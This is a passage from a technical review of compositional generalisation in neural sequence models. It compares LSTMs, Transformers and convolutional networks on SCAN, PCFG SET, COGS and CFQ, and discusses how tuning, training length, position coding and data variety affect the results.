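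Attention may also have helped with long outputs. When Lake and Baroni forced the networks to stop at the correct length, accuracy rose from 20.8 to 60.2 per cent for the best GRU with attention, but only from 13.8 to 23.6 per cent for the best overall LSTM, which had no attention. However, the two networks also differ in cell type and size.

### The effect of cross-attention alone

Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, made a cleaner comparison by training each kind of cell with and without cross-attention under the same settings. They ran each configuration three times and used a separate validation set to decide when to stop training. Each table entry shows percentage accuracy without attention, then with it.

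| Cell | Random | Longer outputs | "Turn left" | "Jump" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 75.6 / 100.0 | 0.2 / 9.6 | 26.7 / 81.1 | 0.0 / 1.9 |
| GRU | 100.0 / 100.0 | 14.4 / 18.1 | 53.4 / 59.1 | 0.0 / 12.5 |
| LSTM | 99.8 / 100.0 | 10.1 / 15.6 | 56.5 / 83.8 | 0.1 / 9.7 |

Cross-attention raised every average that was not already perfect, though some of the gains are uncertain. With attention, the scores on "turn left" had standard deviations of about 15 to 17 points. On "jump", the GRU scored 12.5 per cent, ten times Lake and Baroni's best score, but still got seven out of eight commands wrong.

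The simple network without attention scored 75.6 per cent on the random test, while Lake and Baroni's best network of this kind scored under 1.5 per cent. This gap comes only from differences in settings and training procedure, and it is larger than the average gain from attention in the earlier study. A single low score on SCAN is therefore poor evidence about what an architecture can learn.

Cross-attention had a much larger effect once the training set contained some evidence of how "jump" combines with other words. Bastings and colleagues added a few longer "jump" commands to the training set and tested the networks on the rest:

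| Added "jump" commands | LSTM without / with attention (%) | GRU without / with attention (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 / 40.2 | 0.2 / 58.2 |
| 8 | 2.5 / 62.2 | 3.3 / 88.0 |
| 32 | 21.3 / 98.6 | 42.4 / 99.6 |

After one example such as "jump around left thrice", the LSTM with attention did better than the LSTM without attention did after 32 examples. So cross-attention can supply much of what a recurrent network needs to recombine words, but it does not make the network treat "jump" as a verb like the others. The standard "jump" test mostly measures whether a network will treat it that way after one example.

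Bastings and colleagues also questioned whether SCAN requires composition at all. Most commands translate phrase by phrase, so a network can do well by moving a pointer through the input and counting repetitions. To test this, they stopped feeding the decoder the action it had just written. The networks with attention still scored 100 per cent on the random test. When the researchers reversed the benchmark, so that networks had to turn actions into commands, the same change reduced the GRU's accuracy from 99.8 to 51.2 per cent. On the reversed "jump" test, no network scored above 0.3 per cent, with or without attention.

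### Transformers and convolutional networks on SCAN

*Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Furrer, van Zee and colleagues, 2020) collects scores for many architectures and adds new results for Transformers. The list includes a convolutional network tested by Dessì and Baroni (2019), in which each layer combines a token with its near neighbours. The convolutional design used for translation has cross-attention in every decoder layer, but no recurrence or self-attention. The table shows percentage accuracy, with a dash where the list has no result.

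| Missing from training | LSTM with cross-attention | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jump" in longer commands | 0.0 | 1.0 | 69.2 |
| "Turn left" in longer commands | 82.6 | 99.6 | – |
| "Jump around right" | 100.0 | 100.0 | – |
| Any verb with "around right" | 0.0 | 53.3 | 56.7 |
| Any verb with "opposite right" | 16.5 | 3.0 | – |
| Any verb directly followed by "right" | 30.0 | 92.0 | – |
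| Longer outputs | 14.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Transformer's scores range from 62 points above the LSTM's to 14 points below. Both failed on "jump", the test closest to the "dax" example. The convolutional network did far better than either, so an architecture can make progress on this test without self-attention. On "around right", the convolutional network and the Transformer scored about the same, and the LSTM scored zero. The two models that succeeded there differ from the LSTM in having no recurrence.

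Scores also varied widely between Transformers. Furrer and colleagues trained a second one, a small version of T5 with no prior training on text. It scored 45.7 per cent on "turn left", compared with 99.6 for the first, and 5.3 per cent on "around right", compared with 53.3. On longer outputs it scored 19.4 per cent. They could not explain these differences, which are about as large as most of those between the Transformer and the LSTM, and concluded that the traditional SCAN tests do not allow a clear ranking of architectures.

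### Nested string operations

The Transformer's advantage is most consistent on PCFG SET, whose inputs are nested instructions for editing strings of letters. In "append swap F G H , repeat I J", for example, "swap" exchanges the first and last letters of F G H, "repeat" doubles I J, and "append" joins the results into H G F I J I J. Hupkes and colleagues trained an LSTM, a convolutional network and a Transformer on about 85,000 such instructions. All three models had attention from the decoder to the input.

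| Test | LSTM | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Pairs of functions missing from training (systematicity) | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| More functions than in training (productivity) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Each score is the share of outputs that were fully correct, averaged over three runs with similar results. For the systematicity test, Hupkes and colleagues removed four pairs of adjacent functions, such as "swap repeat", from the training set, though each function still appeared there next to other functions. The Transformer did better than the LSTM on all four pairs, by 13 to 26 percentage points.

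This result supports the Transformer more clearly than anything on SCAN, but only part of the advantage is specific to the missing pairs. The Transformer led by 13 points on the ordinary test set. Removing the pairs lowered the LSTM's score by 26 points and the Transformer's by 20, which widened the lead to 19. The ordinary test also includes new combinations of functions and strings, so the original 13-point lead may partly reflect composition, but it may also reflect a general difference in how well the models learned the functions.

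The drop surprised Hupkes and colleagues because the ordinary test already seemed to require recombination. They suggest that a model may learn a frequent pair of functions as a single unit. For "repeat copy swap echo", it could then apply two stored pairs instead of four functions, as long as both pairs occurred in training. Storing combined tables in the symbol task is the same shortcut.

In the productivity test, the training instructions had at most eight functions and the test instructions at least nine. Both architectures scored low, but for different reasons. The LSTM did about as badly on instructions with the same number of functions after ordinary training, which included some long instructions, so a lack of long examples was not the main cause of its low score. The Transformer did worse than after ordinary training, so the lack of long examples did lower its score, though it still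 scored higher than the LSTM.

The architectures differed especially clearly on "reverse", which puts a string in the opposite order. It was considerably harder than "echo", "swap" and "shift" for the LSTM and the convolutional network, but about as easy as those three for the Transformer. Hupkes and colleagues attribute this to the architectures, because recurrence and convolution encode each token together with its neighbours in order, while self-attention is not tied to any order. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing one component. Cross-attention can also visit input positions from last to first, so it is not obvious that reversal should be hard for an LSTM that has it.

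Another of their tests resembles the "jump" test on SCAN but gave quite different results. Hupkes and colleagues gave four functions a second name and used the new names only in instructions with no other function. They then replaced the old names with the new ones in longer instructions and checked whether each model's output stayed the same. It did so 90 per cent of the time for the Transformer and 60 per cent for the LSTM. Both outputs were also correct in 84 per cent of all cases for the Transformer and 53 per cent for the LSTM. The Transformer could therefore use a word in combinations after seeing it only in isolation, which it could not do with "jump". The number of training examples may explain the difference. The new names occurred in 0.1 per cent of the training set, or about 85 instructions with different strings, whereas SCAN's training set has only one distinct command with "jump".

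A high score does not mean that the Transformer works through an instruction part by part. Hupkes and colleagues also made each model compute the innermost part first, put the result back into the instruction, and continue outwards. The final answer matched the model's answer when given the whole instruction at once in 54 per cent of cases for the Transformer and 46 per cent for the LSTM. This procedure may exaggerate the inconsistency, because it can give a function strings longer than the five letters allowed in training.

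Hupkes and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions about LSTMs, convolutional networks or Transformers from any of these results. They took the settings for each model from earlier work on translation and did not search for better ones. The LSTM had two layers, the Transformer six in the encoder and six in the decoder, and the convolutional network fifteen in each. The optimisers and learning rates also differed.

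### English sentences and their logical forms

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) compared models of similar size, and the Transformer's advantage almost disappeared. Models in this benchmark translate English sentences into logical forms. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes a formula in which the hedgehog is the agent of an eating event and the cake is what it eats. The training set might contain "hedgehog" only as a subject, while the test set includes "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the object. The benchmark covers 21 such differences between training and test data, with 1,000 test sentences for each.

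All three models had cross-attention, two encoder layers, two decoder layers, and between 9.5 and 11 million parameters. On sentences like those in training, they scored 96 to 99 per cent. The next table shows their accuracy on the gaps, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Model | Accuracy on the gaps (%) |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 35 ± 6 |
| LSTM reading left to right | 32 ± 6 |
| LSTM reading in both directions | 16 ± 8 |

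On COGS, the scores of the Transformer and the one-directional LSTM differ by half the standard deviation of either. The two LSTMs' scores differ much more from each other, although both models have cross-attention and the same kind of cell, so a result for one LSTM with attention does not necessarily hold for another. The LSTM that Hupkes and colleagues tested on PCFG SET also read its input in both directions, and it is unknown whether a one-directional encoder would have narrowed the gap there.

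Eighteen of the 21 gaps put a familiar word into a familiar structure. The other three require a new structure: a longer chain of nested clauses, a longer chain of prepositional phrases, or a prepositional phrase attached to the subject when training attached it only to objects. All the models scored at or near zero on these three. If those scores are treated as zero, the Transformer averaged about 41 per cent on the other eighteen, the one-directional LSTM 37 and the bidirectional LSTM 19. The Transformer reliably mastered one of the eighteen, using a verb in the passive after seeing it only in the active. On most of the others, it could do well or badly depending on its initial weights and the order of the training examples. A Transformer with five times as many parameters did no better overall.

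The LSTMs were better at producing long outputs, even for familiar kinds of sentence. On ordinary test sentences whose logical forms exceeded 95 tokens, the LSTMs scored 68 per cent and the Transformers 13 per cent.

### Splits that separate combinations as far as possible

In each test so far, the researchers chose by hand which combinations to leave out of training. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019), Keysers, Schärli and colleagues developed a method that makes the combinations in training and testing as different as possible while keeping the parts nearly the same. They applied it to CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions that a model must translate into queries for a database of facts, mostly about films.

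They generated the questions with grammatical and other rules, and recorded which rules each question used. The individual rules are the atoms, and combinations of rules are the compounds. For either kind of element, the divergence between the two sets is

$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha},$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the frequencies of element $k$ in the training and test sets. Keysers and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for atoms, which rewards similar frequencies, and to 0.1 for compounds, where the main question is whether the training set contains a compound at all. Suppose that a compound has a frequency of 0.5 in the test set and 0.01 in the training set. With $\alpha = 0.1$ it contributes 0.34 to the sum, two thirds of what it would contribute if the frequencies were equal. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it would contribute only 0.07. A compound that never occurs in training contributes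 nothing in either case.

Keysers and colleagues created the hardest splits, three for CFQ and three for SCAN, with a compound divergence of about 0.7 and an atom divergence of at most 0.02. They tested an LSTM with cross-attention, a Transformer and a Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. The figures are mean accuracies with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Model | CFQ, random split (%) | CFQ, hardest splits (%) | SCAN, hardest splits (%) |
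|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with cross-attention | 97.4 ± 0.3 | 14.9 ± 1.1 | 6.1 ± 2.2 |
| Transformer | 98.5 ± 0.2 | 17.9 ± 0.9 | 1.1 ± 0.5 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 ± 0.3 | 18.9 ± 1.4 | 1.2 ± 0.7 |

The Transformers have a small lead over the LSTMs on CFQ, but the LSTMs lead on SCAN. The Transformers' lead also does not appear on every CFQ split. Furrer and colleagues list scores of 34.9 per cent for the Transformer and 28.9 for the LSTM on the first split, 8.2 and 5.0 on the second, and 10.6 and 10.8 on the third.

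The models also failed in similar ways. On the first split, 68 per cent of the errors were on questions that all three got wrong. Their most common mistake was to leave out part of the query. For "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?", where M0 and M1 stand for films, the query needs four statements about who did what, because each verb applies to each film. All three models got this question wrong in every run, and one model's answer omitted the editing of M1. The training set had 1,432 questions that joined two verbs and 909 that joined two objects, but none that did both.

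Across splits of CFQ, compound divergence accounted for 81 to 88 per cent of the variation in each model's accuracy, while the ratios between training and test example lengths accounted for 11 to 22 per cent. Accuracy on CFQ therefore depended far more on how much the test combinations differed from those in training than on which of the three architectures was used.

### Possible causes of the remaining gap

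Adding cross-attention to an LSTM does not reliably raise its accuracy to a Transformer's, as PCFG SET and some of the SCAN tests show. On COGS and CFQ, the Transformers failed nearly as often as the LSTMs. Self-attention in the encoder is one possible reason for the Transformers' lead on PCFG SET and those SCAN tests. The states that cross-attention retrieves from an LSTM encoder already mix each word with the words before it, whereas self-attention can combine words selectively.

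The convolutional network on PCFG SET provides some evidence for this explanation. It had position codes and cross-attention but no recurrence, and it was deeper than the Transformer. Yet on missing pairs of functions, it did not score significantly higher than the LSTM, and it scored 16 points lower than the Transformer. Removing recurrence and adding layers were therefore not sufficient in that experiment. But on "jump", the convolutional network scored 69.2 per cent and the Transformer scored 1.0, so self-attention is not generally what allows a network to recombine words.

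Depth remains a possible factor. In Ramesh and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer needed at least two or three layers to compose a permutation and a bijection in the direct format, and these benchmarks have outputs of the same kind. On PCFG SET, where the Transformer led by 19 points on systematicity, it had three times as many layers as the LSTM. On COGS and CFQ, where both had two layers, it led by only three points. Depth might therefore explain most of the gap, but the tasks also differ, and a Universal Transformer with six layers scored only one point higher on CFQ than the two-layer Transformer. Settling the question would require varying the depth of both architectures on PCFG SET.

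Position codes could account for some of the Transformers' failures on long outputs. An LSTM applies the same update at every step, however long the output. Transformers and convolutional networks usually add a code for each position, and SCAN's length test required output positions that had not appeared in training. Both scored zero on that test, while the LSTM scored 14.1 per cent. In the productivity test on PCFG SET, by contrast, the test inputs averaged 33 tokens and the training inputs ran to 53. Most input positions were therefore familiar even though the number of functions was not, and the Transformer came out ahead. However, a modified Transformer with convolutions in its early layers scored 19.8 per cent on SCAN's length test, so the failure is not inherent in self-attention.

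Tuning may matter as much as any of these. Keysers and colleagues tuned their models on a random split of CFQ and used the same settings for SCAN, so neither architecture had settings chosen for the harder tests. On "jump", an LSTM with cross-attention scored 0.0 per cent for Keysers and colleagues, at most 1.2 per cent for Lake and Baroni, and 9.7 per cent for Bastings and colleagues. When one architecture's score varies this much between laboratories, a gap of a few points between two architectures is weak evidence that one is better.

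An experimenter could isolate self-attention by replacing only the recurrent encoder with a self-attention encoder of the same depth, keeping the decoder and its cross-attention fixed, and tuning both versions separately. None of these benchmark studies did so. Even that experiment would not fully reproduce the missing comparison in the symbol task, because cross-attention reaches only the input and not the intermediate results a model has already written. An LSTM would also need attention over the states for its own output.

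## Experiments that change the training and keep the architecture

Most of the benchmark scores above come from a single training set per test, and from settings that researchers borrowed from translation or tuned on ordinary test data. If different data or longer training can change one architecture's score by more than the gap between the two architectures, that gap is weak evidence about architecture. Several groups have since varied the training data, training length and smaller design details while keeping the basic LSTM or Transformer.

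### More verbs in the same number of examples

Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, returned to SCAN's "jump" test, on which both architectures had scored close to zero. Besides "jump", only three SCAN verbs, "walk", "run" and "look", combine freely with words such as "twice". They added verbs such as "swim" and "clap", which follow the same grammar and have their own actions, and discarded old examples to keep the training set from exceeding its original size of about 13,200 commands. The training set still contained "jump" only once, as a command on its own, and the test set stayed the same.

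Accuracy rose with the number of verbs for both the LSTM and the Transformer, and Patel and colleagues describe the scores at the upper end as near-perfect. The Transformers matched some architectures designed for this kind of test and did better than Russin and colleagues' model. In a version with 100 freely combining verbs and ten that appeared only on their own, the best Transformer got 94.5 per cent of 77,060 test commands right. Scores for both architectures varied widely between random seeds, but less as the number of verbs grew.

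With 100 verbs in a set of this size, each verb has only about 130 examples. A network can learn three verbs separately, but with 100 it is easier to fit the data by treating them all the same way. Consistent with this, the vector for "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs as the number of verbs grew, in both LSTMs and Transformers, and later layers tend to treat similar vectors alike.

Patel and colleagues separated learning the rule from learning the word by freezing weights. They first trained a Transformer on 50 verbs with 200 examples each, then continued training on the original SCAN data. The model generalised very poorly to "jump" when all the weights could change, but almost perfectly when they froze the encoder and decoder and trained only the word vectors and output layer. So some weights fit the original training set and also generalise to "jump", but ordinary training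 on that set moves the model away from them.

Lake and Baroni attributed the high scores on "turn left" to the fact that the action of turning left also occurs in the outputs of other commands. Patel and colleagues tested this explanation by making "jump" call for the action WALK throughout the data. "Jump" still appeared only once in training, but the Transformer now scored nearly 100 per cent. Much of the difficulty of the original "jump" test therefore comes from the network having to output an action in sequences after seeing it only by itself.

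The added verbs helped only if they appeared in enough combinations. In one training set, 10 per cent of the verbs had 500 examples each, 30 per cent had ten, and the rest had one. Both architectures struggled with this set but coped with milder imbalances. When there were enough verbs and the examples were spread evenly among them, the Transformer scored highly with 2,000 examples.

### The same change with a wider LSTM

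Jiang, Zhou and Bansal (2022), in *Mutual Exclusivity Training and Primitive Augmentation to Induce Compositionality*, made a similar change and got a very different result for LSTMs. They created 15 new words by adding numbers to existing ones, as in "walk0", and added commands that use them to the training set. The table shows mean accuracy in per cent over five runs, with standard deviations. In the "around right" test, no verb appears with that phrase in training.

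| Training set | "Jump", LSTM | "Jump", Transformer | "Around right", LSTM | "Around right", Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 ± 0.3 | 3.5 ± 1.7 | 10.3 ± 3.2 | 19.9 ± 10.4 |
| With new words | 3.3 ± 1.9 | 63.7 ± 15.5 | 97.7 ± 1.2 | 84.5 ± 15.3 |

On "around right", the new words raised both architectures to high scores, with the LSTM slightly ahead. On "jump", the two architectures had scored almost the same without the new words, but the Transformer led by 60 points with them. With only two new versions of each word, the Transformer reached 77 per cent on the development set, while the LSTM remained below 1 per cent.

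The LSTM's size may explain its failure better than a lack of training, since it ran for 40,000 steps with batches of 512, against 50,000 steps with batches of 128 for the Transformer. Jiang and colleagues used an LSTM of width 512, whereas Patel and colleagues considered only widths of 64 and 128. Patel and colleagues also found that larger models of both kinds generalised worse, even when they did perfectly on ordinary test data. Jiang's Transformer was within the range of sizes that Patel and colleagues had searched. The studies also differed in the number of verbs, with Patel and colleagues using up to 100. Together, they suggest that LSTMs can pass the "jump" test but need more verbs, a smaller network or both.

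Jiang and colleagues also classified the Transformer's mistakes on "jump". Before the change, it produced the wrong structure on 74 per cent of commands. On another 23 per cent, it produced the right structure with the wrong verb, as if the command had been "walk left twice". After the change, these figures fell to 36 and 0.5 per cent. The new words almost eliminated confusion between verbs, and the remaining errors were mostly structural.

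Some other ways of enlarging the training set raise the score by adding the test combinations themselves. To check for this, Jiang and colleagues introduced another verb, "dax", which appeared only on its own, even in the enlarged sets. With an earlier method that recombines fragments of existing commands, the Transformer scored 87 per cent on "jump" but 6 per cent on "dax". With the numbered words, it scored about 65 per cent on both, so it had learned something that applied to verbs in general.

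### Training that stopped too early

The Transformer originally scored only 35 per cent on COGS, largely because training ended too early. Kim and Linzen had used early stopping, which ends training once results on a validation set stop improving. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) switched this off in the original code and changed nothing else, and accuracy rose to 65 per cent. It reached 81 per cent after they also used a fixed learning rate, changed the scaling of the input vectors and turned off label smoothing, which keeps a model from becoming too confident. The original setup was also so unstable that changing the random seed from 1 to 2 reduced accuracy to 2.5 per cent.

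Early stopping hurt accuracy on new combinations because the validation sentences resembled the training sentences. Models got nearly all of the validation sentences right early in training, and after that, validation accuracy was no use for telling a better model from a worse one. Accuracy on the new combinations was still rising. In some runs, the checkpoint that early stopping would have chosen was less than half as accurate on them as the final model.

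The scaling of the input vectors also affected generalisation in ways that validation accuracy did not show. When a Transformer adds absolute position codes to its word vectors, the relative size of the two matters. The original design multiplies the word vectors by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is their number of dimensions. Csordás and colleagues compared this with no scaling and with dividing the position codes by $\sqrt{d}$. On COGS, all three versions scored 100 per cent on ordinary validation data. On the new combinations, the original design scored 78 per cent, the version with no scaling 62 per cent, and the version with divided position codes 80 per cent.

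Even on a validation set of new combinations, loss can be a misleading guide to accuracy. Csordás and colleagues saw loss and accuracy both rise on CFQ and COGS. Suppose a model raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.99 on one example and lowers it from 0.1 to 0.01 on another that it already gets wrong. The first change reduces the loss by 0.10 and the second increases it by 2.3, so the total loss can grow while more answers become correct.

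On PCFG SET, training the Transformer for about 237 passes through the data instead of 25 raised its score on missing pairs of functions from 72 to 87 per cent, and on longer instructions from 50 to 65 per cent. Longer training might also have helped the LSTMs on the symbol task, which Ramesh and colleagues stopped training after 150 passes. Those LSTMs had fitted the training chains, but this does not show that their accuracy on new chains had stopped improving.

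### Relative positions and shared layers

Csordás and colleagues obtained further gains from two changes to the Transformer that leave attention in place. The first is relative position coding. Instead of adding a code for "position 23" to a token's vector, the model adjusts attention according to the distance between two tokens. In one simple version, the score between positions $t$ and $s$ is

$$\frac{q_t \cdot (k_s + r_{s-t})}{\sqrt{d}},$$

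where $r_{s-t}$ is a learned vector for that distance. A pattern such as "look two places to the left" then works anywhere in the sequence, including positions that training never reached.

The second change is to use the same weights in every layer, as in the Universal Transformer. In a standard Transformer, a function learned in the second layer is not available in the third unless the model learns it again there. Ramesh and colleagues described this difficulty for the direct format. With shared weights, every layer can use the same copy. The network also becomes recurrent in a sense, because it applies the same operation repeatedly to its own output, though once per layer rather than once per token.

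The table shows the scores in per cent. The middle column is for standard Transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained with absolute position codes and better settings.

| Test | First published Transformer | Standard design, retrained | Relative positions and shared layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCFG SET, missing pairs of functions | 72 | 87 | 96 |
| PCFG SET, longer instructions | 50 | 65 | 85 |
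| COGS | 35 | 80 | 77 |
| SCAN, outputs longer than 26 actions | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| CFQ, hardest splits | 18 | 20 | 20 |

On SCAN's original length test, which trains on outputs of up to 22 actions, relative positions raised the Transformer's accuracy from 0 to 20 per cent, above the LSTM's 14.1 per cent. About 80 per cent of the test commands also contain combinations missing from the training set, so length is only part of the difficulty.

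None of these changes had much effect on the Transformer's performance on the hardest splits of CFQ. Poor settings therefore don't fully explain its original failure there, which makes CFQ better evidence of a real limitation than COGS or PCFG SET.

In *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks*, Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues (2021) tested more combinations of such choices on twelve datasets, half of them algorithmic tasks such as addition. A small Transformer with absolute positions averaged 13.7 per cent, and the best relative coding raised this to 35.4 per cent. A model with a similar coding and a copy decoder averaged 40.3 per cent. The copy decoder mixes the usual output probabilities with a second set that attention takes directly from the input tokens. The best model also had more and larger layers with shared weights, and averaged 52.7 per cent. A model with shared layers reached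 49.3 per cent with no more parameters than the first model, so size was not essential.

Relative positions raised accuracy on adding numbers longer than those in training from 0.5 to 98.8 per cent, but no variant scored above 1.7 per cent on SCAN's "jump" test. Patel and colleagues solved that test by changing the data, so better design and more varied data seem to address different problems.

Changing the form of the output also improved accuracy. On COGS, Ontañón and colleagues had the Transformer's encoder label each input word with its role and the word it depends on, and a fixed program assembled the logical form from these labels. This model reached 78.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 47.5 per cent for one of their better models that wrote out the logical form itself. It scored between 23 and 68 per cent on the three kinds of new structure that every model in the original study had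 failed on. On CFQ, a more compact query format raised the best scores from about 33 to 55.5 per cent. In both cases, the Transformer had apparently analysed more of the input correctly than its accuracy with the original output format suggested.

Some details that papers rarely report affected the results. When Ontañón and colleagues reimplemented their model in another software library, they could not reproduce some of their results until they matched the initial weights and the placement of layer normalisation. Such differences can easily contribute to a performance gap between two architectures.

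### Whether LSTMs were tuned as carefully

Csordás and colleagues and Ontañón and colleagues retrained only Transformers. The next table compares the first published scores for both architectures with later scores from models retuned without extra training data. Scores are percentages, and a dash means these studies trained no comparable LSTM.

| Test | First LSTM | First Transformer | Retuned LSTM | Retuned Transformer |
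|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| SCAN, "around right" with any verb | 0.0 | 53.3 | 10.3 | 19.9 |
| SCAN, hardest splits | 6.1 | 1.1 | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| COGS | 32 | 35 | – | 81 |
| PCFG SET, missing pairs | 53 | 72 | – | 96 |
| CFQ, hardest splits | 14.9 | 17.9 | – | 20 |

Where both the Transformer and the LSTM have retuned scores, retuning did not reliably favour the Transformer. On "around right", the Transformer's lead shrank from 53 points to 10. On SCAN's hardest splits, the LSTM of Jiang and colleagues stayed ahead, although the Transformer's score comes from a different study, *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (2021), which used a modified Transformer. On COGS, PCFG SET and CFQ, comparing a retuned Transformer with an original LSTM would exaggerate the gap. Early stopping may have held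 back the LSTMs on COGS, as it did the Transformers.

Jiang and colleagues treated the two architectures more equally than most studies do. They set aside a tenth of the test combinations as a development set and used it to choose the best checkpoint of each, which avoids the validation problem. But they took the Transformer's settings from Csordás and colleagues, who had looked for settings that help with new combinations, and the LSTM's from *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021), which gives an LSTM a dictionary of likely word translations.

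With that dictionary, an LSTM scored 82 per cent on COGS, about the same as the best Transformer of Csordás and colleagues. An LSTM that had to learn the dictionary during training did better than a plain LSTM, but significantly worse than one given a dictionary that a separate procedure had built beforehand. *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* explains that models easily reach perfect training accuracy on COGS, so training puts little pressure on them to learn word meanings that generalise.

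Patel and colleagues came closest to equal tuning. They considered the same number of values for learning rate, batch size, dropout, width and depth in both architectures, though the LSTM's learning rates were higher and its networks were narrower and shallower. There were 144 combinations for the LSTM and 288 for the Transformer, because the Transformer's number of attention heads also varied. This is the study in which both architectures learned to generalise to "jump".

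Changes to the training objective show how much depends on the starting point. Conklin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize*, paired each training batch $B_t$ with a batch $B_g$ of similar examples, which often contain the same words in other combinations. They minimised

$$L_{B_t}(\theta) + L_{B_g}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{B_t}(\theta)\big),$$

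where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\alpha$ for the size of a trial update. The second term is high if an update that helps with the first batch does not also help with the second, so it discourages memorising whole phrases. Conklin and colleagues reached 47.6 per cent on the first of SCAN's hardest splits. When Jiang and colleagues applied the same method to their own LSTM, it scored 24.3 per cent, barely above the 21.5 it achieved without the method.

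Jiang and colleagues designed a training objective that penalises a model for giving a command's output when the command has been slightly altered. It raised their LSTM's score on the second split from 13.5 to 38.7 per cent without changing the architecture or the data. That gain is larger than the original difference between LSTMs and Transformers on any of the hardest SCAN or CFQ splits.

Whether a network generalises compositionally also depends heavily on chance. Ontañón and colleagues cite an experiment by Liška and colleagues (2018) in which about 2 per cent of 50,000 training runs of recurrent networks scored above 80 per cent on a compositional task, although nearly all the networks fitted the training data. Recurrent networks can evidently learn a compositional solution through ordinary training, but they rarely did in that task.

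### Variety of structures

The data experiments on SCAN test new words in familiar structures. New structures had seemed much harder. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, attribute this difficulty to the training data, whereas some researchers had taken it to be an inherent weakness of Transformers. The paper defines type diversity as the number of ways to build a phrase of a given type. COGS has dozens or hundreds of words of each type but only a few ways to build a noun phrase.

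Their main test is the one from COGS in which prepositional phrases move from objects to subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned". They added other kinds of noun phrase to the training set one at a time, but never the tested structure. Each row of the table includes the additions above it, except that the first row is a control with 60 per cent more sentences of the original kinds. The figures are means and standard deviations over 12 runs.

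| Addition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| More sentences of the original kinds | 1.7 ± 1.7 |
| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone" as subjects | 6.2 ± 4.3 |
| The same phrases as objects | 16.8 ± 8.5 |
| Adjectives | 26.0 ± 13.7 |
| Relative clauses | 55.4 ± 18.2 |
| Plurals | 69.3 ± 12.7 |
| More verb tenses | 73.3 ± 10.2 |
| Two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4 ± 1.9 |

The control added verb tenses, which introduce no new kind of noun phrase. It made little difference, as Moisio and colleagues had predicted, so the larger dataset did not cause the improvement. The second and third rows suggest that the model benefits from evidence that different noun phrases are interchangeable. Phrases like "a dog eating a bone" provide this evidence when they occur as both subjects and objects. If they occur only as subjects, little in the training data connects them with the prepositional phrases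 that occur in objects.

COGS has two other tests of new structure, both with deeper nesting. Moisio and colleagues consider them practically impossible for models that write out logical forms, because the correct answers contain variable names that never occur in training. The zero scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence about composition. This explanation also fits the partial success of Ontañón and colleagues' labelling model, which did not have to write the names.

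Moisio and colleagues compared words and structures directly by creating 120 versions of SCAN with varying numbers of verbs, verb phrases and larger commands. With little variety, accuracy on a new item of any type was around 0 to 3 per cent, and with enough variety of that type it rose to between 60 and 90 per cent. New structures were no harder than new words. In a training set of fixed size, adding variety of a different type could lower accuracy. With 90 added verbs, accuracy on "jump" was 93 per cent, but also adding 90 kinds of verb phrase reduced it to 76 per cent, because each verb then had fewer examples.

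These results conflict with a general reading of Keysers and colleagues' finding that accuracy falls as compound divergence rises, because here both rose. Keysers and colleagues increased divergence by making the test combinations less like those in training, whereas Moisio and colleagues increased it by adding more kinds of combination to the training set without changing the test. The same divergence value can therefore result from a harder test or from better training data.

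On SLOG, a larger set of structural tests based on COGS, similar additions and some changes to the output format raised the average score from 27.7 to only 47.7 per cent. Scores on one test, with relative clauses in the subject, stayed close to zero. Moisio and colleagues trained only Transformers, so it is not known whether LSTMs would benefit equally from varied structures.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) reached a similar conclusion about image recognition in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* They varied the amount of data separately from the variety of concepts and combinations, and found that variety drives generalisation. With more combinations in training, vision models learned to represent images as sums of vectors, one for each concept. They prove that this structure allows perfect generalisation from a few combinations.

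### Coverage, equivalence and scale

Results on chains of functions depend just as much on how researchers divide the data. Pruthi and colleagues found that Transformers trained in the direct format do well on an unseen sequence of functions mainly when it is equivalent to one from training. Many sequences give the same output on only some inputs, so the result depends on how much agreement counts as equivalence. Accuracy was 4 per cent when sequences that agreed on as little as 1 per cent of inputs had to stay on the same side of the split, and 84 per cent when only those that agreed on at least 95 per cent had to. The architecture was the same for both splits, which nominally tested unseen functions.

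They also suggest two reasons why the direct-format Transformer of Ramesh and colleagues scored above zero on bijections. Its score included training compositions, and the identity functions created equivalent chains. The first reason is enough to explain the score, which never exceeded what the model would get by memorising those compositions and guessing the rest. The second doesn't apply when each slot has its own functions, because moving an identity function to another slot then doesn't produce an equivalent chain.

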